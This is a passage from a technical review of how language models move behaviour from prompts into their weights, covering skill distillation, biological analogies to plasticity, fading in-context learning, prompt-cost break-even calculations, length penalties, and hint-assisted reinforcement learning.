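| Attempts made without a skill | 54.7% |
| Attempts made with a skill, which stayed in the training text | 71.5% |
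| Attempts made with a skill, which the researchers deleted | 82.5% |

The skill improved the recordings, and deleting it afterwards helped the model act without it. Part of the improvement in the recordings may be because tasks that a model can solve unaided tend to be easier. Absorbing skills also worked well as preparation for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the full set of recordings, with the false references masked, followed by GRPO reached 96.4%, compared with 92.0% for GRPO alone.

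### Which skills to keep as text

Liu, Ai and colleagues separate skills useful in many settings, such as debugging or code review, from those that depend on one system, such as instructions for a company's private interface. Training could put the private instructions into a model's weights, but that would help with few other tasks. Some of these skills also include current information or working software that weights can't replace.

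For SkillCore, the researchers took sessions in which agents had used general skills successfully and removed every trace of loading the skill, but kept the agent's later actions. After checks, about 10,000 sessions remained for training. Models trained only on these got better at working without general skills, but stopped loading the specific skills they still needed. To prevent this, the researchers added a quarter as many sessions with the skill calls left in.

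| Model and training | Loads a skill when it needs a specific one | Change in quality when a general skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 50.0% | – |
| 8B, edited sessions only | 13.2% | +54.4% |
| 8B, with added sessions | 52.6% | +42.8% |
| 72B, before training | 65.4% | – |
| 72B, edited sessions only | 7.0% | +16.0% |
| 72B, with added sessions | 65.8% | +7.3% |

The added sessions restored the habit of loading skills but reduced the gain, by more than half in the larger model. The paper's headline improvements of 54.4% and 24.8% both come from models trained without these sessions, the second on twice as much data.

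The quality scores come from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which rated short continuations of recorded sessions. The tools returned their recorded results whatever the agent did, so the scores don't show whether it would have finished the task. The 8B model improved about as much on skills that never appeared in its training data as on those that did, so it may have learned good general working habits more than the contents of particular skills.

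Even a general skill should stay available as text until the model can do without it, which is hard to test. SKILL0 drops a skill if the model does equally well with and without it. Wang and colleagues point out that this can mean the model has absorbed the skill or that it fails either way. Among the 844 skills they tested, SKILL0's rule would discard 53% of those where the model fails either way. This does little harm during training, where a skill that doesn't help has no use. But a library that discarded such a skill would wrongly record it as mastered, when it may only need rewriting.

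Wang and colleagues propose removing a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it and the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. The second condition is needed because a high score may only mean that the task is too easy to need the skill, which was the case for nearly half of the high scores. On a separate benchmark, deleting the 18 skills that met both conditions made no detectable difference to performance, while deleting all the skills lowered it by 19 points.

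The test results also varied by model, differing between at least two of the four models tested for 37% of skills. One model may still need the written instructions for a skill that another has absorbed, which is a reason to keep them in a shared library even after some models stop using them.

*Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes an option between keeping a skill as text and training it permanently into the model's weights. It trains a separate low-rank adapter for each skill on example tasks carried out with that skill. When an agent needs the skill, the system loads the adapter instead of the full instructions. This saves space in the prompt, but the system still has to choose the right skill each time. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, while written instructions can be used with any model.

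## How task stability and prompt reliability decide where a behavior is stored

A model can often get the same answer from its prompt or its weights. Which one it comes to rely on depends partly on how often the right answer changes and how often the prompt is right. Biologists use the same two conditions to predict whether a trait will be plastic or fixed.

### The rule in biology

Plasticity is better than a fixed trait if conditions change unpredictably and the available cues are a good guide to them; otherwise, a fixed trait does better. If an inherited response is right 90% of the time, an animal does worse by following a cue that is right only 80% of the time. But if conditions become so variable that the inherited response is right only half the time, the animal does much better by following the same cue.

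*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) illustrates the rule with male soapberry bugs, which guard their mates from rivals. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have encountered. In Florida, where the ratio is steadier, males guard the same amount even when researchers expose them to varying ratios in the laboratory.

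Some experimental evidence also supports this. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, varied both conditions over 30 generations of fruit flies and found that their combination determined whether learning evolved. But Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that direct tests are difficult, partly because the relevant kinds of change are hard to measure.

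Very fast change can make learning useless. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023), simulated agents had to learn the values of foods. The agents evolved lower learning rates when feedback was noisier, as the rule predicts. As the values changed more often, the evolved learning rate rose at first, then fell, eventually to zero. The agents could not learn one set of values before the next replaced it, so they did better by relying on the average values.

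### A test in small transformers

Ku and colleagues tested the rule in transformers with four layers, which they trained for 50,000 steps on one of two tasks.

In the first task, the prompt gives ten points on a sine wave and the model predicts the wave's height at another position. The researchers made the prompt less reliable by adding random noise to the points. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1:

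θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ.

Here θₜ is the amplitude and horizontal position of the wave at training step t, and θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw. If α is 0, the wave at each step is unrelated to the one before, and if α is 1, the wave never changes.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from different alphabets. Every character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labeled images, one of which shows the same character as the image the model must label. The model can copy the matching image's label or remember the character's label from training. The researchers varied the chance ρ that a label in the prompt was correct from 50% to 100%. They also varied the chance γ that a character kept its label from one training step to the next. In this task α = 2γ − 1, so α is 0 if labels change at random and 1 if they never change.

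To find out which source a model relied on, the researchers gave it prompts built from a different task than the one in training. They then calculated

S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights),

where E_prompt is the model's error if the prompt is right and E_weights is its error if the training task is right. A model that follows only the prompt scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. For example, if the prompt implies a height of 0.8, training implies −0.2 and the model answers 0.6, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, and the score is 0.94.

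For each task, the researchers tested every combination of 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of reliability. They added nine settings for a later test and ran each setting three times, training 819 models in total.

The results mostly followed the rule. On sine waves, the models relied on the prompt heavily when the waves changed a lot and the points had little noise, but this reliance fell steeply as α approached 1. On Omniglot, prompt reliability mattered most when α was below 0.95, and reliance on the prompt dropped sharply only when labels almost never changed.

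At an α of 0.95, a label changes every 40 training steps on average. Each step contains 128 questions, so a given character comes up only about three times before its label changes, which gives the weights little chance to learn the label. At an α of 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps and the character comes up about 158 times.

In the sine-wave experiment, a higher α also narrows the range of waves, because the formula for θₜ averages new draws with old ones. At an α of 0.8, amplitude and position vary only a third as much as at 0. Some of the shift towards weights may therefore have happened because one average curve fitted most of the waves fairly well. The Omniglot experiment doesn't have this problem, since about half the characters have each label at every level of stability.

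### The exception with perfect prompts

When the prompt was always right, the Omniglot models kept using it even if the labels never changed. Under the biological rule, a fixed response should have replaced use of the prompt. Ku and colleagues offer two explanations. Using the prompt may have almost no disadvantage for the model, or learning all the labels may be so difficult that the model never learns them.

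The first explanation depends on what biologists call maintenance costs. *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* defines these as the resources an organism spends on detecting and responding to conditions, whether or not those conditions change. The transformers had no such cost. They were the same size and processed the same prompt however they reached their answers, and their training penalized only wrong predictions. A company that runs a prompt millions of times does have such a cost, because it pays to process the prompt each time.

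Ku and colleagues describe the exception as a departure from biology, but the departure may be smaller than it seems. *The role of phenotypic plasticity in the establishment of range margins* says that evidence for costs of plasticity in nature is hard to find, except in a few special cases such as the ability to learn. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* argues that costs or genetic limits must often exist, because no organism is completely plastic. If the costs are often small, animals may also keep plastic traits they could do without.

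### Why the cheaper strategy comes first

A model's final state doesn't show how it got there. On Omniglot with fixed labels, models relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to relying on their weights. On sine waves with an α of 0.8, they relied on their weights first and on the prompt later, especially when the prompt was accurate.

Ku and colleagues explain both patterns by how hard each strategy is to learn. On Omniglot, a model that uses the prompt only has to find the matching image and copy its label, while a model that uses its weights has to memorize 1,623 labels. On sine waves, the weights only have to store one typical curve. To use the prompt, the model's layers have to fit a new curve to ten points, which is a much harder calculation to learn.

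The researchers measured these costs by training models in conditions that strongly favored one strategy and adding up the errors over the whole of training. A strategy that a model learns quickly has a low total. This measure, based on a quantity called *prequential codelength*, can be written

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ; θₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer yₜ for input xₜ, using the weights θₜ₋₁ it has learned so far. For sine waves, they added up squared errors instead. Using the prompt was cheaper on Omniglot and using the weights was cheaper on sine waves, which matches the order in which the strategies appeared.

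Two tasks can differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied how hard a strategy was to learn within one task. They reduced the number of Omniglot characters in stages from 1,623 to 100, keeping α at 0.999 and prompt labels correct 95% of the time. If questions are chosen at random, a model needs about 13,000 on average to see all 1,623 characters, but only about 520 to see all 100. With 1,623 characters, the models relied on the prompt throughout. With 100, they first relied on their weights, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt. This is good evidence that the difficulty of learning a strategy affects which one comes first, because the basic task and the accuracy of the prompt stayed the same.

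It is less obvious why the models with 100 characters switched at all. At an α of 0.999, each label still changed about 25 times during training, so labels stored in the weights kept going out of date. The learning rate also fell as training went on, which would have made the weights slower to correct. Ku and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### In-context learning that fades

The move from prompt to weights can be very slow. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models on Omniglot characters whose labels never changed. The prompt always included correctly labeled images of the character being tested, so the models could either use the label in the prompt or recall it from their weights. They first learned to use the prompt, then slowly lost that ability while their performance on the training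 task kept improving. An earlier study with the same setup missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

The 2023 study also used fixed labels and a prompt that was always right, as in Ku and colleagues' exception, but its training lasted up to a thousand times longer. Perhaps Ku and colleagues' models would also have come to rely on their weights with more training. The comparison isn't exact, since their characters had only two possible labels and those in the 2023 study had 1,600.

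Deeper models still lost in-context learning. The loss was slower in wider models and when there were more characters to memorize. It also came later when some characters were moderately more common than others, but when the imbalance was extreme, the models never learned to use the prompt. The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which preserved in-context learning throughout training, although the models then stored few labels in their weights.

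The researchers suggested that a model abandons a strategy that works because attention, the step that finds the matching image, never matches perfectly, so stored labels eventually give slightly better predictions. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found support for this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. When they put exactly the same image in the prompt and the question, which makes matching easier, the models kept using the prompt.

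The 2025 study also found that the trained models used both their weights and the prompt. Its main experiments used a two-layer model with two labeled images in the prompt. By the end of training, the model had learned which label belonged to each character and ignored which image the label accompanied in the prompt. But it still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the prompt. It picked that label over the other one 98.7% of the time, even with no matching image, but did barely better than chance when the right label was missing.

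A model can therefore stop following its prompt and still depend on it. Ku and colleagues' score, which is based on conflicts between the prompt and the weights, would count such a model as relying on its weights. Researchers also have to remove the prompt to find out whether a model has internalized a behavior.

Both strategies used the network's second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the answer. They competed for the first layer, which at first linked each label to the image before it and later stopped doing so. But they also helped each other through the second layer they shared. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data where only the prompt could help, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a model that had already settled on the later strategy.

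The researchers reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, training minimizes

(M₁ + μ)M₂ + k‖a‖²‖d‖².

M₁ is the error of the strategy that follows the prompt, which has parts a, b and c. M₂ is the error of the later strategy, which has parts d, b and c. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer. The last term is zero only if a or d is zero, so only one strategy can remain in the end. The second strategy takes longer to learn because d is larger than a, so the first gets ahead. But if μ is above zero, only the second strategy can bring the total to zero, so it eventually replaces the first. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the total to zero, and the first remains because it is learned faster.

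### Social learning in a world that never changes

A good source of information reduces the disadvantages of plasticity, but selection won't necessarily favor it. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, showed this by adding social learning to Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. The organisms could observe ten successful members of the previous generation and bias their guesses accordingly. Each observation of a switch had a 90% chance of being correct.

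At one setting, an organism followed this information 80% of the time and guessed at random otherwise, which raised its chance of setting each switch correctly from 50% to 82%. With ten undecided switches, it had about a one in seven chance of getting them all right in a single guess, compared with one in 1,024 without the information.

Le measured selection directly, as the change in fitness associated with each additional undecided switch. When the target never changed, undecided switches lowered fitness in all 132 runs of the main experiment. In a separate comparison, social learning reduced this penalty by a factor of 12.6, or 24.8 if organisms also leaned towards the majority, but undecided switches never became an advantage.

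Plasticity becomes an advantage only if the target changes. If one of the 20 switches in the target flips with probability ψ in each generation, the benefit of leaving one more switch undecided is

(ψ/20)(F − 1),

where F is the expected fitness of an organism that can still learn the target, and 1 is the fitness of one that cannot. The benefit is zero if ψ is zero, however good the social information is. Better information lowers the cost on the other side of the calculation, so a smaller amount of change is enough to favor plasticity. When organisms relied on social information completely, selection began to favor undecided switches at a ψ between 2% and 5%. At a weight of 80%, this took between 12% and 18%.

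Without social learning, nearly all populations lost the target at a ψ of 1% or more, before selection could favor plasticity. They could not recover it because there is no mutation, as in the original, and this probably exaggerates the danger. Le also acknowledges that the results may not apply to problems where partial solutions help.

In populations that started with few undecided switches, social learning raised the share that remained from 17% to 33%, even though selection acted against them throughout. They survived because the penalty had become too weak to outweigh chance. Earlier researchers had often taken high remaining plasticity as a sign that selection favored it. The same mistake could be made with language models, because a model that keeps using an accurate prompt may do so only because training put little pressure on it to stop.

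### What applies to large language models

None of these studies trained a large language model. Singh and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they replaced the images with word representations from Meta's Llama models. In-context learning still faded, but the model was doing the same artificial task of matching items to labels. They suggest that no one had documented such a loss in large models possibly because language has a great many words, most of them rare. Both properties delayed the loss in their experiments.

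Large models also learn many tasks at once, so one model can store some things and read others from the prompt. Ordinary training should tend to store what stays the same across examples, such as grammar or an assistant's manner, and leave what varies, such as the contents of a user's document, to the prompt. The small models make this a reasonable expectation, but their exact thresholds won't carry over, since they depend on the learning rate and on how often each item comes up.

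Where a behavior is stored depends on how stable the task is in the training data, which can differ from how stable it is in the world. If all of a model's training text comes from one president's term in office, the president's name looks like a permanent fact. The model may store the name in its weights and keep giving it after an election, even if the prompt includes the new president's name.

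The rule also applies only if training lets the model use either the prompt or its weights. Context distillation trains the model to work without the prompt, so a developer can use it to store an instruction in the weights even if that instruction will be out of date next week.

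## Inference cost as the pressure that moves behavior into weights

Keeping an instruction in the prompt costs a developer money every time the model runs, while training it into the weights is mostly a one-time cost. In the biological models, selection replaces a learned behavior with an inborn one only if having to learn it is enough of a disadvantage. The running cost of a prompt could similarly lead developers to train the behavior into the weights, if that cost is large enough to matter and whoever is paying it can retrain the model.

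### What a prompted behavior costs

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, including its reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed output tokens from the companies' main models at five times the price of input tokens.

Even routine work can need long instructions. For example, the definitions of Anthropic's standard web browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request before the model opens a page.

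Prompts also take time and memory to process. Zhong and colleagues ran 32 requests at once on a small model, each about a different 2,048-token document. Replacing the documents in the prompts with adapters raised the model's output from 5,200 to 8,300 tokens per second and cut memory use from 19.2 to 13.6 gigabytes.

An instruction can cost much more if it pushes a prompt past a price threshold. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, but $0.50 if the prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. A 2,000-token instruction normally costs $0.0002, but it adds about $0.04, or 200 times as much, if it lengthens a prompt from 99,000 to 101,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a similar surcharge above 272,000 tokens.

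Relying on prompted instructions also leads to errors, because models tend to overlook relevant information in long prompts, and an agent that keeps its instructions in separate files may not load the right one.

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms keep the right settings for life once they find them. A model keeps nothing from its prompt, so the cost of processing it recurs at every use, as if an animal had to relearn a skill each time it needed it. A more important difference is that the effort of learning directly reduces an animal's number of offspring, whereas the bill for a prompt affects later models only if someone acts on it.

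### The break-even number of uses

If C is the cost of training, including data and testing, and s is the saving per use, training pays for itself after

N = C/s

uses. Suppose training removes a 2,000-token instruction, and input costs $3 per million tokens, as Anthropic listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each call then costs $0.006 less, and a $600 training run pays for itself after 100,000 calls.

*Prompt caching* raises the number of calls needed before training pays for itself. When several requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can process that text once, save the result and charge less for reusing it. Cached input for Sonnet 4.6 cost a tenth of the normal price. At that price, training saves $0.0006 per call and pays for itself after 1,000,000 calls.

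The table repeats the calculation for newer models, again assuming 2,000 tokens and a $600 training run. The $600 is illustrative and probably too low for the largest models.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $0.30 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | 150,000 | 3,000,000 |
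| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 37,500 | 1,500,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 3,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 37,500 | 750,000 |

Saved text expires, and Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to save it for five minutes. If 90% of calls to Sonnet 4.6 reuse saved text and the rest save it again, the prompt costs an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215 of the normal price, and training pays for itself after about 465,000 calls.

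Few developers should use the uncached figures. A developer who makes 100,000 evenly spaced calls a year makes one about every five minutes, which is roughly often enough to keep the prompt cached. Developers with enough calls to justify training can therefore usually get the cached price, unless text near the start of the prompt changes from call to call.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prompt caching saves for agents that research questions on the web with a 10,000-token system prompt. Caching the system prompt cut the cost of a session by 81% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay before the first token fell by only 6 to 31%, so a developer who needs fast replies may still want a shorter prompt even when the cost of a long one hardly matters.

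Longer answers from the retrained model can cancel the saving from removing the prompt. On Sonnet 5.5, a cached 2,000-token prompt costs as much as 20 output tokens, so training saves nothing if the retrained model's answers are 20 tokens longer. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) therefore calculates break-even points between pairs of prompts using logged token counts for each call, instead of estimating costs from the length of the instruction.

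Sometimes a developer can avoid the cost of training altogether. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, measured how eight worked examples in a prompt change the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that gather information from earlier tokens:

u = wu′ + b.

Here u′ is the head's output with no attention on the examples, w is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the text, and b is the examples' contribution to the output. The researchers averaged w and b over a few sample questions, then applied the averages to new questions without the examples. Each new question then takes about as much compute as it would with no examples in the prompt. The method gives much of the benefit of the examples, though usually not all of it.

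### Lost accuracy and changing needs

The simple formula assumes that the trained model works as well as the prompted one. If training adds a share ℓ of wrong answers, and each wrong answer costs v, the break-even number becomes

N = C/(s − ℓv).

Suppose training makes one extra answer in 200 wrong, and each error costs $1. The original saving of $0.006 per call falls to $0.001, and recovering the $600 takes 600,000 calls. At the cached price, the developer loses money on the average call, and training is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than six errors per 10,000 answers.

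Accuracy can also favor training. If an error costs $1 and the trained model makes one fewer per 1,000 answers, training saves another $0.001 per call, which is more than the saving on cached tokens. AI Engineer's summary of a 2024 talk by Corbitt, the head of a fine-tuning company, lists consistency as a reason to train, along with cost and delay. A prompted model may be able to do a task but still occasionally break the required format.

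The instruction may also have to change before the training has paid for itself. Suppose the developer makes n calls a month, and changes arrive at random at an average rate of h per month. The model then runs for 1/h months on average before a change, and training is worth its cost if

n(s − ℓv)/h > C.

With 100,000 calls a month and no loss of accuracy, the $600 takes one month to recover without caching and ten months with it. If changes come every ten months on average, the chance of recovering the $600 before the next one is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, without caching and e^(−1), or about 37%, with it. The expected saving with caching is exactly $600, so the developer breaks even on average.

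OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1. A $600 fine-tuning run that finished just before the notice would need about 1,100 calls a day to recover its cost at the uncached saving of $0.006 per call, or about 11,000 a day at the cached saving.

### Who applies the pressure

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for using its prompt, as Ku and colleagues showed with small transformers, so the pressure to move behavior into the weights has to come from people or from an extra term in the training objective.

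Application developers pay for the tokens but usually can't retrain the leading models. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027.

AI companies can retrain their models for less per behavior because they are training new ones anyway. Adding examples of a common behavior is a small extra expense that they can spread over all their customers. But customers who pay by the token also pay for the prompt, so Anthropic would earn less from each request if it trained the browser instructions into its models.

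A company has more reason to shorten prompts if its customers pay a flat fee, if it is short of computing power, or if a competitor does the same work for less. CloudZero quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, arguing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that buyers should compare prices per completed task, not per token. If they do, every token the company cuts makes its offer more attractive.

In reinforcement learning, developers can add a *length penalty*, which lowers the reward for long answers. Because the penalty normally counts only the tokens a model writes, not those it reads, it discourages written reasoning but doesn't train the model to work without a developer's instructions.

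### What length penalties remove

In the simplest design, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token costs λ. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows why this tends to reduce accuracy. If Acc(L) is the accuracy at length L, training maximizes

Acc(L) − λL,

which is highest where one more token would raise accuracy by exactly λ. At that length, more reasoning would still help.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an extreme example with a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a λ of 0.005, so using 100 tokens offsets half the value of a correct answer. The table shows its results on GSM8K, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

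| Training steps with the penalty | Average tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the reward rose. If the model had learned to do the missing steps internally, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. It seems to have skipped some of them instead.

Other penalties did less harm, probably because many traces contain unnecessary text. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer shortened reasoning by over 56% on average but lowered accuracy by 3.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A penalty aimed at the less important steps gave the same average accuracy as one spread evenly over all steps, with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

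The penalty in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) cut token use on MATH-500 by more than half at comparable accuracy, though the advantage shrank on harder problems. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that its penalty mostly removed repeated self-checking. Training used only math problems, but answers also became shorter in science, coding and other subjects, with little loss of accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether shortening answers inevitably reduces accuracy. *DLER* (2025) attributes the loss to the rest of the training procedure, and one of its methods recovered all the lost accuracy with 47% fewer tokens. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) considers some loss unavoidable with explicit penalties. Early in its training runs, shorter answers were more often correct, but this relationship weakened as training went on. With a stronger penalty, the same reduction in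 length lowered accuracy more.

Both results make sense if training removes redundant text first and then necessary steps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports this, since it found that accuracy in math and coding peaked at an intermediate length. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), training two small models broke down once compression passed about 1.6 times. Accuracy fell to zero, and the models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The paper attributes this to traces that no longer held enough of the calculation. The 1.6-times threshold can't apply to every model and method, since other penalties have halved traces without a collapse.

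Shorter traces are weak evidence that reasoning has moved into the weights, because a model can often write less with no change to its weights. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a model's internal state how much reasoning remains. When little remains, it lowers the probability of words that start another round of checking. On six math tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with unchanged weights used 16 to 39% fewer tokens and was at least as accurate as before, so the omitted text must have been redundant.

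When another method made the same model skip its usual reasoning, accuracy fell much more, from 92.0% to 80.0% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2024. Researchers could test whether a length penalty moves reasoning into the weights by measuring accuracy without written reasoning before and after training. An improvement would be good evidence of a transfer like the one Deng and colleagues found when they gradually removed written steps.

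Developers can also train a prompted habit of brevity into a model's weights. In *CAC-CoT*, Choi, Kwon and Lee (2025) prompted a model to write compact reasoning, with rules for when to stop, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on about 1,400 examples. On easy questions in English, the fine-tuned model averaged 286 tokens, while a similar model trained on long traces averaged 1,138, and it was right almost as often (98.8% compared with 99.3%). At Sonnet 5.5's output price, the 852 tokens saved would cost $0.0085, more than 40 times as much as a cached 2,000-token prompt. To save money, developers therefore have much more reason to shorten a model's reasoning than to train instructions into its weights.

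### What keeps behaviors in the prompt

Developers can shorten a prompt without training the model. Zhong and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2, which cuts a document to about a quarter of its length, and SnapKV, which keeps the cached computation for only 256 of the document's 2,048 tokens. Average F1 was 50.4 with the full document, 32.9 with LLMLingua-2 and 39.4 with SnapKV. Both methods still scored higher than the team's best adapter, which reached 30.0, although SnapKV had to process the document again for each new question.

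Cheaper models also weaken the case for training. For work that can wait, OpenAI's discounted rates are $1.50 per million input tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and $0.05 for GPT-6 Luna, the replacement it recommends. The input cost of a 500-token question is $0.00075 on the tuned model. On Luna, the same question with a 2,000-token prompt costs $0.000125, a sixth as much.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that prompting was now "cheaper and faster" because newer models follow instructions better. The article's publisher sells tools for managing agents' skills and context, so it benefits if developers stop fine-tuning. But Mistral, which offers fine-tuning, also advises developers to start with prompting, because prompts need no training data and are easy to update.

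If 1,000 companies each have their own 2,000-token instructions, training them all into weights at $600 each costs $600,000, and each company's own usage has to reach the break-even number, whereas an instruction they all share needs only one training run. Customers' instructions can also conflict, so a provider can't put them all into one set of weights and would have to store and load an adapter for each company.

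### Which behaviors should move first

If inference cost is the main pressure, behaviors that are common, stable and require long prompts should move into the weights first, while those that are rare, changeable or require only short prompts should stay in the prompt. Absorption should also slow as prompts get shorter. After training has cut a 2,000-token prompt to 200 tokens, removing the rest saves only a ninth as much as the first cut. Selection was similarly weak on the last few switches in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

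According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize told developers that a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, while most others improve their prompts and tools instead. This fits the idea that only companies with very heavy use can recover the cost of training, but those companies also have more money and specialist staff, which could also explain the difference.

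Inference cost explains the history of written reasoning less well. "Let's think step by step" is only a few words long, so no one would have trained models to reason without it just to save those tokens. The training also made answers more expensive, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer as it trained. Developers trained this behavior into the weights because it raised accuracy. Cost became important later, when they added penalties to shorten the traces.

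Tool instructions are another difficult case for this account. Anthropic's standard tools for operating a computer are the same for every customer and add about 4,500 tokens to a request, yet their instructions remain in the prompt. The account can partly explain this, because caching makes those tokens cheap and customers pay for them. The tools are also less stable than they seem, with versions dated January 2025, November 2025 and August 2026.

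These cases are too few to show how much cost matters compared with accuracy. A better test would track the instructions one company gives to successive models and check whether the ones it drops had cost the most in total. Researchers would also have to confirm that the newer models still behave as the dropped instructions specified, because a company may drop an instruction it no longer wants its models to follow.

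## Whether prompting first makes training faster

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so a group in which every attempt fails leaves the weights unchanged. A temporary hint in the prompt can produce some successes to reinforce, but the model still has to learn to succeed without it.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

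If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.08% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If a hint raises the success rate to one in 10, about 57% of groups contain a success.

A hint can also help too much. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as

s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

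where p is the success rate. For groups of eight, this is 99% if p is 0.5, and 57% if p is either 0.1 or 0.9. At a success rate of 99.99% it is back to 0.08%, so a hint that gives away the answer is as useless for training as no hint.

Selection in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation was likewise strong only for organisms with an intermediate number of undecided switches, between about 8 and 15. Giving a model part of a solution is like setting some of those switches from outside. But the organisms' offspring inherited the correct genes that had made learning possible, while the part supplied by a hint isn't in the model's weights until training puts it there.

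Unsolved problems are common in training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights 32 attempts at each problem in a large math collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. Rewarding more varied word choices made the model's output increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Adding easy problems stalled its progress on the hard ones, though it improved on the easy ones.

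### Training with temporary hints

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a hint only after all eight of its attempts at a problem had failed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the hints from reference solutions, at three levels: a relevant concept, a plan and a calculation step. The system tried the most abstract hint first and stopped as soon as a hint led to a correct answer, which then replaced one of the eight failed attempts. The model got no hints for the first 15% of training, so that it could first learn what it could without them.

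Qu and colleagues prompted the model with the opening lines of human-written solutions. They took 256 problems that the model had failed 128 times each and, for each one, looked for the shortest opening that let it succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts included the opening. Training rewarded only what the model wrote after the opening, so the model was never trained to copy it.

Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints based on the first model's failed attempts. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model both write the hints and solve the problems, and gave hinted attempts less weight as the model began to succeed without hints.

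The table gives accuracy in percent on math tests, with no hints during the test. The tests differ between studies.

| Method | Model | Before training | GRPO alone | GRPO with temporary hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Solution openings, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 29.1 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Learned hints, Xia and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
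| Learned hints, Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Self-written hints, *Teach to Learn* | Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 47.6 | 53.8 |

Hints helped in every row, but some of these gains are less certain than they look. Three quarters of Scaf-GRPO's lead comes from the three smallest of its seven tests. On one of them, the rise from 30.0% to 43.3% means four more problems solved. Xia and colleagues also compared Scaf-GRPO with other methods, using different models and training problems, and it did no better than plain GRPO (21.5% and 41.0%).

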